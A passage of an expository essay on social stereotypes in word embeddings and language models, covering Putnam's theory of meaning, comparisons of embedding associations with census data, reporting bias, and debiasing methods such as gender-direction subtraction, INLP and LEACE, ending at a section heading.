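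Language models learn stereotypes of this harmless kind. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) tested models from 2018 and 2019 on sentences that left out a noun but listed properties people commonly attribute to it. For something that "has fur", one model's top guesses were dog, cat and fox. When the list also included claws, teeth, a brown colour and a home in the woods, its top guess was "bear". A reader without such assumptions would struggle with most stories about bears, because writers rarely mention that bears have claws.

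However, Putnam's account supports the 2016 argument less than it first appears to. He set malicious stereotypes aside, except where the language itself is malicious (as with a slur, presumably). He also thought that proper names require no stereotype, since a speaker can use the name "Sanders" correctly while knowing nothing about Sanders. Yet the WEAT results on race and on careers both come from people's names. Putnam would not have counted whatever puts some names closer to "pleasant" than others as part of knowing how to use them.

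The opposing view is that definition and reference are enough to account for a word's meaning. Jerrold Katz held that if the things we call cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, we would have discovered that there are no cats, presumably because being an animal is part of what "cat" means. Putnam thought we would have discovered that cats are robots. Saul Kripke proposed that a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker, starting with the people who first gave the name, and that speakers don't have to pass on a description with it. None of these accounts would make the sex of a typical nurse part of what "nurse" means. A definition of "nurse" would include looking after patients, and the word refers to male and female nurses alike.

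Putnam (1970) agreed in *Is Semantics Possible?* that definitions work for some words, such as "bachelor" and "hunter" (one who hunts). Many words for social categories look like "hunter", since a programmer programs, a teacher teaches, and an immigrant has immigrated. Definitions may not fully capture these words, since Putnam also thought it conceivable that paediatricians could turn out to be Martian spies. But they depend less on stereotypes than "tiger" does, which makes it harder to use his theory to show that gender is part of the meaning of "programmer".

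Putnam's own test is whether other people would say that a speaker doesn't know what "nurse" means. They would be unlikely to say that about someone who had never noticed that most nurses are women. That person might be puzzled by the phrase "male nurse", so knowing the stereotype does help with reading. But a reader can know a stereotype without believing it, just as someone can follow a story about witches by knowing what people used to think witches did, without thinking that anyone did it.

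### Telling harmful associations from harmless ones

The claim that an algorithm can't pick out the prejudices is hard to dispute for GloVe. It works from a table of counts, where the link between insects and unpleasantness is the same kind of number as the link between African-American names and unpleasantness. The table doesn't record that only the second link has kept people from getting job interviews.

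Checking associations against the facts wouldn't solve this. Bryson points out that people strongly associate the right hand with good and the left with bad, an association that is false but now does little harm. The association between women and lower-paid work may be true, but an employer could still do harm by acting on it.

People also disagree about which associations are prejudices. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that mental illness carries more stigma than physical illness, both among people and in embeddings, and ask who should decide whether that needs correcting. Specialists are often unclear about such questions too. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and found that their motivations were often vague and lacked reasoning about values.

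The claim is much weaker for modern language models, because people also write about the consequences of prejudice. A model that processes whole sentences learns from news reports about discrimination, accounts by its victims and arguments over what counts as a stereotype. A current chatbot can explain why disliking wasps is different from disliking people with African-American names, so an algorithm can learn which associations people condemn. But it learns this from writers who disagree and change their minds, so what it learns still reflects a standpoint. Recognising a prejudice also does not remove the association, because a model can learn both the prejudice and the objections to it.

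The prejudices a model learns depend on who wrote its training text. In early IAT studies, Korean Americans found Korean names easier to pair with pleasant words, and Japanese Americans found the same for Japanese names. African Americans, by contrast, showed a preference for European-American names, though a weaker one than European Americans did. Bryson suspects that the names of whichever group dominates a culture pick up pleasant associations. The researchers couldn't test the Korean and Japanese pattern in embeddings because they couldn't tell who had written which part of the web.

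The draft sensibly recommends training on text with as little prejudice as possible, but this advice is hard to reconcile with the word "necessarily". If some collections of text contain less prejudice than others, how much prejudice a system learns depends partly on which text its developers choose.

### The ugly duckling theorem

One commenter on Princeton CITP's post gave a shorter argument for the draft's conclusion: "One can't have induction without bias". The comment linked to the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. The theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

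Three objects are enough to see how it works. Call the swans Ada and Bo and the duckling Cy. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each of them, such as "is a swan" or "is asleep". For counting purposes, two predicates are the same if they are true of exactly the same birds. Each predicate is true or false of Ada, true or false of Bo, and true or false of Cy, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates:

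- one that is true of none of them
- three that are true of one bird only (Ada, Bo or Cy)
- three that are true of two birds (Ada and Bo, Ada and Cy, or Bo and Cy)
- one that is true of all three

Ada and Bo share two of these predicates, the one true of only them and the one true of all three. Ada and Cy also share two, and so do Bo and Cy. If similarity means the number of shared predicates, all three pairs are equally similar. With any larger number of objects, every pair still shares exactly a quarter of the possible predicates.

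The result seems absurd because the count includes odd predicates such as "is either Ada or a duckling" and weights them the same as "is a swan". To make the swans more alike, someone has to give "is a swan" more weight. The theorem therefore proves that judging similarity requires weighting features. Embeddings are based on which words occur nearby, with no weight given to spelling. Enough weight on spelling would put "nurse" next to "purse".

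In the draft's wide sense, bias is unavoidable in any representation that puts similar things close together. But the theorem allows any weighting. A system for comparing job applicants could give weight to qualifications and none to sex, though it might still not be *category-blind*, because some qualifications are proxies for sex. The theorem also applies to sorting pebbles, which involves no prejudice, so it can't show that a weighting learned from human text will be prejudiced. That requires evidence about the text, which tests like WEAT provide.

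### Governing what the system does

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommended leaving the representation intact and controlling how the system acts on it. They compared an AI system to perception followed by action, and objected that "debiasing", which alters embeddings to remove associations, gives the system a less complete picture of the world. In their words, "Awareness is better than blindness". Their proposal seeks equal treatment in the system's behaviour rather than an *equal* or *category-blind* representation.

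The draft's best reason is that the same association can be harmful in one task and useful in another. Gender stereotypes about jobs would be bad in a program that assesses applicants, but they would help a historian infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. The draft also argues that corrections built into the representation would be hard to adapt as ideas about prejudice change.

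In *FAQ for our semantics paper*, Bryson (2017) describes how such a system might use embeddings to help it understand language and draft sentences, then filter what it says through explicit rules that people can inspect. For example, a rule could change "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot" to "their tie". Phone keyboards already do something similar when they predict words from statistics but do not complete certain rude ones. Children, too, absorb associations from language while adults tell them to treat people fairly.

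In *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?*, Bryson (2016) also worries about who would choose what our language changes to, and asks whether technology companies should be setting new norms. The same question arises for rules about behaviour, because somebody has to write those too. But outsiders can read a rule and argue with it, which is difficult with 300 altered numbers.

Schmidt thought the draft asked too little of engineers. He argued that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation system should be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult one before changing an embedding would in practice be "tantamount to telling them to do nothing". He also allowed for a milder reading, in which engineers should debias embeddings when they use them rather than when they distribute them, and on that reading the two sides hardly disagree.

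Rules about wording also don't cover decisions that involve no words. For example, a program can rank a woman lower for a programming job without writing "he". For such cases, Caliskan and colleagues point to mathematical definitions of non-discrimination, which constrain the decisions themselves.

Researchers have since tested whether language models can reliably act against their own associations. The draft's evidence was a 2016 study in which people's IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively they behaved in a laboratory. Even if that holds for people in general, modern chatbots are not built the way Bryson suggested. A phone keyboard can keep its list of banned words separate from its statistics, so an engineer can read the list. Post-training a chatbot instead adjusts the same internal numbers that hold its associations, so there is no separate list to read.

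## How far text matches the world it describes

A common defence of what models learn is that it merely describes the world, which would make it neutral in the *accurate* sense. On this view, if most nurses are women, a model that links "nurse" with "she" has learned a fact, and any objection should go to hospitals and nursing schools. Researchers can check this for jobs, at least, because governments count who does them.

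### Fifty jobs and fifty names

In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used the GloVe embeddings to score 50 occupations from the 2015 US labour statistics by how strongly each was associated with women rather than men. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect rising linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship.) For 50 names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Jamie and Leslie, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

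These results are impressive for a program that had only word counts, and they are hard to explain unless text carries information about who does what. The choice of words probably improved them a little. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped the jobs they couldn't shorten. They also picked popular names across the whole range from mostly male to mostly female, and correlations tend to be higher when the true values are spread out.

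Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison to most of the twentieth century. In embeddings built from Google News, the correlation between a job's gender association and the share of its workers who were women was about 0.71. They also built a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, using American books and other texts from the period. Gender association and women's share of jobs were correlated in every decade, though the correlation was as low as 0.35 in the weakest. A given association score also corresponded to roughly the same share of women in each decade. As women took up more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average association between jobs and men weakened at a similar pace. This supports the defence, although any two trends that move in the same direction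 for forty years will correlate.

The match is looser for other groups and other measures. Garg and colleagues used surnames to measure ethnic associations, which correlated with a group's share of each job at about 0.53 for Hispanic Americans and only 0.25 for Asian Americans. They couldn't test Black Americans, because Black and white Americans share too many surnames. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, compared seven ways of measuring gender association with the 2010 census figures for 104 professions. The correlations ran from 0.05 to 0.63. The measure that had given 0.90 for 50 occupations gave 0.51, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Bommasani and Liang used different embeddings and a correlation based on ranks. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found that popular systems all link "nurse" with women and "CEO" with men,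 but differ on other occupations in the strength of the association and sometimes in its direction, in which case they can't all match the same workforce.

### Perfect correlation, wrong numbers

Even a very high correlation leaves room for large errors, because it ignores the level and the scale of the numbers. Suppose that three models imply these shares of women in five jobs (all the figures are invented):

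| Job | Real share | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 10% | 5% | 42% | 0% |
| Surgeon | 30% | 15% | 46% | 25% |
| Baker | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Teacher | 70% | 35% | 54% | 75% |
| Nurse | 90% | 45% | 58% | 100% |

Each model's figures rise linearly with the real shares, so each has a correlation of exactly 1 with them. Model A halves every share, which makes nursing a mostly male job. Model B pulls the shares towards the middle. Model C exaggerates the differences between jobs, and although it is never more than ten percentage points out, it shows no female carpenters and no male nurses. On average, A is wrong by 25 percentage points, B by 19 and C by 6.

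The scores in the 2016 study ran from about −2 to 2 and weren't percentages. The researchers related them to the workforce by fitting a line to the official figures. Fitting a line removes the kind of error that A and B make, so a good fit can't show that the error was absent.

Garg and colleagues found that the embeddings for each decade wrongly placed jobs with equal numbers of men and women closer to words for men than to words for women. This lean almost vanished in the Google News embeddings. Murillo and colleagues found a cruder version of the same error in translation systems. All fifteen systems they tested on Basque sentences favoured masculine forms.

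### Whose view of the job?

An association in text that tracks the workforce may reflect something else that tracks it too, such as people's ideas about jobs. Garg and colleagues used ratings from US crowdworkers of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The embeddings matched these ratings (correlation of about 0.81) better than they matched the census (about 0.67). When the embeddings associated a job with women more strongly than its workforce would suggest, the crowdworkers tended to do so too. In the preprint of the same study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) analyzed the ratings and the census shares together. The ratings still predicted the embeddings, but the census shares no longer added anything detectable.

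This undermines the simple defence, because text seems to record what people think of a job at least as well as it records who does it. It doesn't prove that embeddings learn only stereotypes, however. The news articles covered many years and the employment figures only one, which makes a close match with the census less likely, and crowdworkers' ideas about jobs are partly accurate.

In the embeddings for the decades before 1950, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 the list included "passive" and "sensitive". The adjectives changed because other Americans had begun to write about Asian Americans differently, so the embeddings were a reasonable description of the writers but a terrible one of the people they wrote about. Garg and colleagues could partly confirm this from surveys in which Princeton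 students chose traits for Chinese people in 1933 and again in 1969. Where the students' opinions had shifted, the embeddings had tended to shift with them.

### What writers leave out

Text would be a distorted record even if no writer held a stereotype. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Writers mention what is notable and omit what readers will assume. People exhale thousands of times a day and very few ever commit murder, yet writers mention murder far more often. A program that estimated frequencies from text would rank murder as more common than exhaling. The phrase "male nurse" is a milder example, since writers are more likely to mention a nurse's sex when they expect readers to assume the nurse is a woman.

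Reporting bias also affects which people get written about. Most librarians in the United States are women, and the word "librarian" leans female in both GloVe and an embedding built from news, but it leans male in English Wikipedia. Bommasani and Liang explain that most of the librarians in Wikipedia held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, that went to men for most of their history. A model that learned from those articles would be wrong about librarians in general even if every article were correct.

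Counting which words appear near each other introduces further errors. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an analysis of schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example of "he went to the doctor". A program that counts nearby words treats this as a link between "doctor" and men, although the sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

About half of all people are women, so an accurate representation should put the word "people" about as close to "women" as to "men". Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this in word embeddings built from 630 billion words of web text. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The general words were closer to the words for men than to those for women. The average difference in cosine similarity was small,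 at 0.017, but consistent enough to give an effect size of 0.47, which psychologists usually call medium.

Bailey and colleagues found smaller differences in the same direction for 538 personality words (0.29) and 252 verbs for what people do (0.26). They also found that the stereotypes were lopsided. Words for women lay closer to traits that people consider feminine, such as "gentle", than to traits they consider masculine, such as "arrogant", while words for men lay about equally close to both. WEAT, the association test from the 2016 study, can't detect this lopsidedness because it subtracts one difference from another and reports a single number.

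The study found that "person" is used more like words for men than like words for women. This held when the researchers removed words such as "he" and "man", which English has long used to stand for anybody, so that usage is unlikely to explain the result. The result also held with a different algorithm and with medical text, and words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web collection. A likelier explanation is that writers mention a person's sex more readily when she is a woman, so "person" and "man" appear in the same ordinary contexts, but the study didn't test this directly. It also doesn't show that anyone believes most people are men, because similarity in how two words are used doesn't measure beliefs about numbers.

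### Younger women, older men

Stereotypes about age are easier to check than most, because age is a number. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, and that occupations with more women have not had younger workers over the past decade.

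Guilbeault and colleagues found that women appear younger than men, on average, in online images. They used human judgements of the age and sex of faces in 657,035 Google images, covering 3,495 social categories that included occupations such as "doctor" and roles outside work such as "neighbour". They found the same pattern in images from Wikipedia and several other collections. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the men were older in Google's images.

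Some of the pictures showed celebrities whose birth dates are public. On the film site IMDb, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on average. Each person's age is accurate, and the distortion comes from who gets photographed, as it does with Wikipedia's librarians.

The pattern is even clearer in language models. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, categories represented as more male were also represented as older, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. For example, the model represented "chairman of the board" as old and male, and "secretary" as young and female. Eight other models showed similar patterns. Many of the categories are not occupations, so the 0.87 cannot fairly be compared directly with the census. The model's associations also helped predict the real ages of men and women in different jobs, so they were partly accurate as well as distorted.

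Guilbeault and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model behind ChatGPT, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

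### Four places where the pattern can change

Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias. Their experiment can't establish that in the strict sense, because they didn't have the model's training data to compare with its résumés. A gap of 1.6 years could be larger or smaller than the gap in the text it learned from. A pattern can change at four points between the world and a model's answer:

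- *World to text*: people write about some things more than others.
- *Text to training corpus*: developers collect and filter only part of what people have written.
- *Corpus to model*: training may strengthen or weaken a pattern in the corpus.
- *Model to output*: the way a system chooses its words or answers may change the pattern again.

Most comparisons span several of these gaps at once. The 2016 study and Garg and colleagues compared the workforce with an embedding, which covers every gap except output. Murillo and colleagues' comparison of the workforce with finished translations covers all four, as does the comparison of the census with the résumés. The comparison of the census with Google's images comes closest to isolating what people choose to publish, although a search engine had already selected the images. Bailey and colleagues measured embeddings rather than text, but two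 different algorithms gave the same result, so the text is a more likely source of it than the algorithms.

Nobody can measure the gap between all text and a training corpus directly, because nobody has all the text, but comparing collections gives some idea of its size. "Librarian" is associated with one gender in Wikipedia and the other in the wider web. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) compared dozens of languages and found the differences its title describes, so a developer's choice of languages also matters. Filtering can matter too. For *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij collected about 2,000 stereotypes from the suggestions that search engines offer for questions like "Why are Asian parents so". They got none about gay, lesbian or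 transgender people because the search engines offered no suggestions for those groups, although such stereotypes exist. Choenni and colleagues also found that a little further training on particular news sources changed a model's stereotypes.

There is some evidence that models amplify the associations in their training text. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that GloVe strengthens the signal in raw word counts, and that an earlier pilot study using raw counts found much weaker associations. This is probably because GloVe compresses the table of counts, which pools evidence from similar words. For example, "nurse" gets some of its link to "she" from "midwife", even in passages that contain no pronoun.

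Bommasani and Liang measured bias separately in the training data, the model and its output, which is unusual. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a smaller version of the model in the age study. For eight words, including "nurse", "carpenter" and "pilot", they counted how often three-sentence passages in the training data linked the word with women or men. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the same link in GPT-2's representations of those passages, and repeated the count on 250,000 texts written by GPT-2. Measured against an even split between men and women, the representations were more biased overall than the training data, while GPT-2's texts were very slightly less biased than the data.

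The finding that GPT-2's writing stayed close to its training data is more secure than the finding that its representations amplified the associations. The researchers measured the training data and the generated text in the same way but used a classifier for the representations, so some of the apparent amplification could come from the change of method. The direction of the effect also varied among the eight words. It makes sense that GPT-2's writing stayed close to its data, because the model drew each word at random according to its probability. This keeps the proportions roughly intact, unlike always picking the more likely pronoun. Two systems with identical representations could therefore copy the same association or greatly amplify it, depending on how they choose words.

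Current chatbots can also understate a pattern, at least when someone asks them about it. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, studied phrases such as "a chiseled jawline", which some guidelines recommend in place of words like "he" when a system describes a stranger. They asked 304 people in the US how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each of 316 physical attributes. For 53% of the attributes, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others, so a description that doesn't name a gender can still convey one.

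Wan and colleagues then asked 16 language models the same question. The correlation with people's average ratings ranged from 0.17 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models mostly gave ratings near the middle of the seven-point scale, whereas people used the whole scale, much as Model B pulls every share towards 50%. Models with post-training came closer to the human ratings in absolute terms than their base versions did, but were not consistently better at ranking the attributes. These results don't show how accurate the models are about bodies, because the standard was what people expect other people to say, which is itself subject to reporting bias. A model may also have a stronger internal association than its cautious rating suggests.

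### Would better data make models accurate?

Better data would surely help a model match a well-documented fact. A developer who knew the share of women among nurses could add or remove text until the pronouns matched it. But the developer would have to do the same for age, ethnicity and every combination of them. Sorting the 3,495 categories in the age study by two sexes and seven age bands gives almost 49,000 shares. Many of these figures don't exist. Guilbeault and colleagues couldn't get US census data that gave both age and sex for individual occupations, so they compared whole industries.

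It would be more practical to let a model learn employment statistics from tables than to make its associations match them. A model that has read the tables can give the share of women in nursing when asked, whatever pronoun it would have guessed for a nurse in a story. This makes its answers more accurate but doesn't correct its associations, which may still affect tasks where nobody asks for a figure, such as scoring a résumé.

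Some associations can't be checked against data because there is no fact for them to match. For example, no survey could establish how "barbaric" a surname should be. For these associations, defending a model as merely descriptive can only mean that it describes people's attitudes.

People may object to a record even when it is accurate. Harvard Law School admitted no women until 1950. A model of American life in 1940 that linked "lawyer" almost entirely with men would have been accurate, but the association would not have included the rule that helped to produce it. A careers service that used the model to judge which pupils were suited to law would have treated the exclusion of women as evidence about their ability.

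People who object to an accurate association in a model are often objecting to its use in present-day decisions, such as ranking applicants, and making it more accurate would not answer them. One reply is that they are blaming the record for the injustice. Campaigners use accurate figures to show that a profession excludes people, and a model that represented the lawyers of 1940 as half female would hide the problem. This is a good defence of a table of statistics, which has a date, a population and usually a footnote. An association in an embedding has none of these, so nothing stops a program from applying it to this year's applicants.

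## Removing group information from representations

Engineers could try to remove an old association from a representation before a program can apply it to this year's applicants. The numbers in a representation are easy to change. Since 2016, researchers have tried to make representations either *equal* or *category-blind*, and making them equal has proved much easier.

### Subtracting a gender direction

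Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied embeddings built from Google News. Arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Starting from "computer programmer" instead gives a result close to "homemaker".

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" located gender in a word embedding by taking ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracting one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences weren't identical, but they shared one main direction, which we can call g and scale to length 1. A word's extent along g is the dot product w·g, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths. The word leans towards "she" if the product is positive and towards "he" if it is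 negative.

The first step subtracts this part from every word that ought to be neutral:

w' = w − (w·g)g

Suppose that g is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "nurse" is (2, 1).

- The extent along g: w·g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2
- The part to subtract: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)
- The new vector: w' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new vector has no extent along g, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If "engineer" starts at (1, −2), its extent is −1, which means it leans towards "he". The same step moves it to (1.6, −1.2), where its extent is also zero. Because each word in this example has only two numbers, the step puts every neutral word on a single line. The Google News vectors have 300 numbers each, so they lose one direction out of 300.

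"Nurse" may still be closer to "she" than to "he", because "she" and "he" differ in more than gender. The second step, equalising, therefore makes the two words in a pair identical except along g, where it places them equally far on either side of zero. Every neutral word is then equally close to both, including "babysit", which used to be much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Equalising also removes some useful differences, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" doesn't have.

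This method requires someone to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 words whose definitions include gender, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries, and treated the rest as neutral. They admit that the choice is partly subjective. For example, "rabbi" is hard to classify because some Jewish congregations have female rabbis. The method therefore depends on a distinction between definition and stereotype that different people draw differently.

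The debiasing method works well by its own standard. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. The embedding's answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", but it still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer. Scores on three standard tests of embeddings changed by less than half a point. This counts against the objection that debiasing necessarily harms meaning, although tests of general word similarity could easily miss small losses.

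### Why the neighbours keep the information

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding words with gender in their definitions. An algorithm sorted the altered vectors into two clusters without being given gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 altered vectors identified the former lean of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy.

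The reason is visible in the formula. After the subtraction, the similarity of two neutral words w and v is

w'·v' = w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

so the only change (before the vectors are rescaled to length 1) is the product of the two extents along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average extent for 327 occupations was 0.08, regardless of sign. For two such occupations, the subtraction changes their similarity by 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006. "Nurse" loses its direct link to "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which used to lean the same way. Anyone who knows how a few of these words used to lean can work out the rest from the company they keep.

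This leftover pattern may not be gender bias, since nurses and caregivers do similar work and their words should be close in any good embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues had raised the same problem with "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but have an obvious connection besides gender. Such closeness therefore isn't always prejudice, but it can still undermine category-blindness. A program that has learned to prefer some male-leaning words on résumés can extend that preference to nearby words, whatever the reason they are close.

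### Erasing what a linear classifier can use

A direction that people pick by hand may miss other traces of gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find them. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one to separate male-leaning from female-leaning words, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated the process on what remained. After 35 rounds on GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance.

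A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. But another non-linear classifier, the one Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. If one classifier fails to recover gender, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

Repeated removal also takes out more than necessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared it with a single removal along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single removal hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of repeated removal, and it changed the representations of other words less.

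Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved why averages matter so much. Their theorem is that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a category if, and only if, all the classes have the same mean vector. A constant guess gives everyone the same score regardless of their numbers. "Beat" means achieving a lower average penalty, where the penalty is any convex one, such as the logarithmic penalty that trains language models. (A convex penalty is one whose graph never bends downwards.)

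To prove one direction, suppose that women and men have the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean, so both groups have the same average score. With a convex penalty, replacing every score with that shared average never increases the average penalty, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

Conversely, if the group means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant guess raises one group's average score relative to the other's. Under logarithmic loss, a small enough term always lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

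LEACE makes the groups' mean vectors equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues tested it on short biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. BERT, a language model from 2018, turned each biography into a vector, and a classifier predicted the profession from it. The classifier was more accurate for women in professions with many women, and for men in the others. LEACE reduced the typical gap between the shares of women and men classified correctly from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

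Erasure of this kind may not remove gender information within a profession, because equal means for all women and all men don't imply equal means for female and male nurses. Haijun He, Fei Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an engineer usually can't make the means equal both overall and within each profession. Suppose that 20% of the women in a dataset are nurses but only 3% of the men. Let n be the average vector for nurses and o the average for everyone else, and suppose that erasure has made each of these averages the same for both sexes.

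- Women's overall mean: 0.20n + 0.80o
- Men's overall mean: 0.03n + 0.97o
- The difference: 0.17(n − o)

If men and women in the same job have the same mean representation, but one sex is more likely to be nurses, the overall means for men and women can match only if nurses and non-nurses also have the same mean. No linear classifier can then pick out the nurses. An engineer who wants to keep information about nursing must therefore choose between hiding gender in the whole population and hiding it among people with the same job. This conflict between blindness and accuracy disappears only when the two sexes are equally likely to be nurses.

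The same study used images rather than text, but the algebra is the same for any vectors. In all four models that He's team tried on photographs of faces, the trait that LEACE erased was still partly recoverable among people who shared another trait.

### What non-linear classifiers recover

Two groups can have the same mean and still be completely separable. Suppose each person is represented by one number, which is 3 for half the women and −3 for the other half, and 1 for half the men and −1 for the other half. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way gives everyone the same score. But a rule that ignores the sign and labels anyone with a number larger than 2 a woman classifies everyone correctly. Even if the rule kept the sign, and so labeled only the people at 3 as women, it would be right about three people in four when the groups are equally large. This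 doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average convex penalties, not the number of correct answers.

Language models are non-linear, so their later layers could in principle use the group information that a linear method leaves behind. A lot of it can remain. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports exploratory tests on chest X-rays in which classifiers predicting patients' sex scored about 0.96 both before and after LEACE, where 0.5 is chance.

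Belrose and colleagues suspected that no general method could block every non-linear classifier without ruining the representation, because a vector could hide a category as thoroughly as a cipher hides a message. Newer methods try to avoid this problem on ordinary data. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove non-linear traces gradually and measure how much useful information is lost. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep different kinds of information more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee of complete removal, but only under stated conditions on the whole population, which a finite sample can't fully confirm.

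### The Proxy Problem

Withholding the category from a program often fails. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020) explains why and calls the difficulty the Proxy Problem.

Her example is a program that predicts whether people are good with computers, using records of other people's age and computer skill. For each new person, it finds the five people on record who are closest in age and takes a majority vote. If most of the older people on record are bad with computers, the program will label a new 75-year-old as bad too, even if she used to write software for a living. Its code doesn't contain the rule "elderly people are bad with computers", but the pattern in the data produces the same results.

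Suppose an engineer deletes everyone's age and uses their trust in Fox News instead. The median Fox viewer was 65, so older people tend to cluster at the high end of the new scale. The votes come out much as before, even though the program has no record of anyone's age. If the engineer deleted this proxy too, the program would use another, because its task is to find whatever predicts the labels.

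Some proxies are also useful evidence. Johnson imagines a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and relies on publication records. Women make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty but only 14–16% of published authors, so this seemingly objective measure puts them at a disadvantage. If the department ignores publications, it loses a reasonable guide to who will succeed by the profession's usual standards. Johnson adds that those standards may reflect past exclusion, in which case a more accurate prediction isn't necessarily fairer. She concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

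The dilemma is worse in some cases than in others. Apart from its link with age, trust in Fox News probably does little to predict computer skill, so an employer could ignore it and give applicants a computer task instead. That would be more accurate and fairer to the retired programmer. But if older applicants did worse on average, the results would still contain information about age, and removing it would make the results less accurate.

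Text contains many proxies for group membership. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (a 2026 study of recruitment embeddings) notes that Amazon abandoned a recruitment model that marked down résumés for containing terms associated with women. Editing the representation can remove proxies that nobody thought to list. In the biographies, the share of women in a profession had a correlation of 0.90 with the classifier's gender gap, for one simple kind of embedding. Earlier researchers who deleted names and pronouns from the text reported a correlation of 0.71. Ravfogel and colleagues left the names and pronouns in and repeatedly removed gender information from the vectors, which reduced the correlation to 0.43 but lowered accuracy at predicting professions by about five points.

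### One representation for every task

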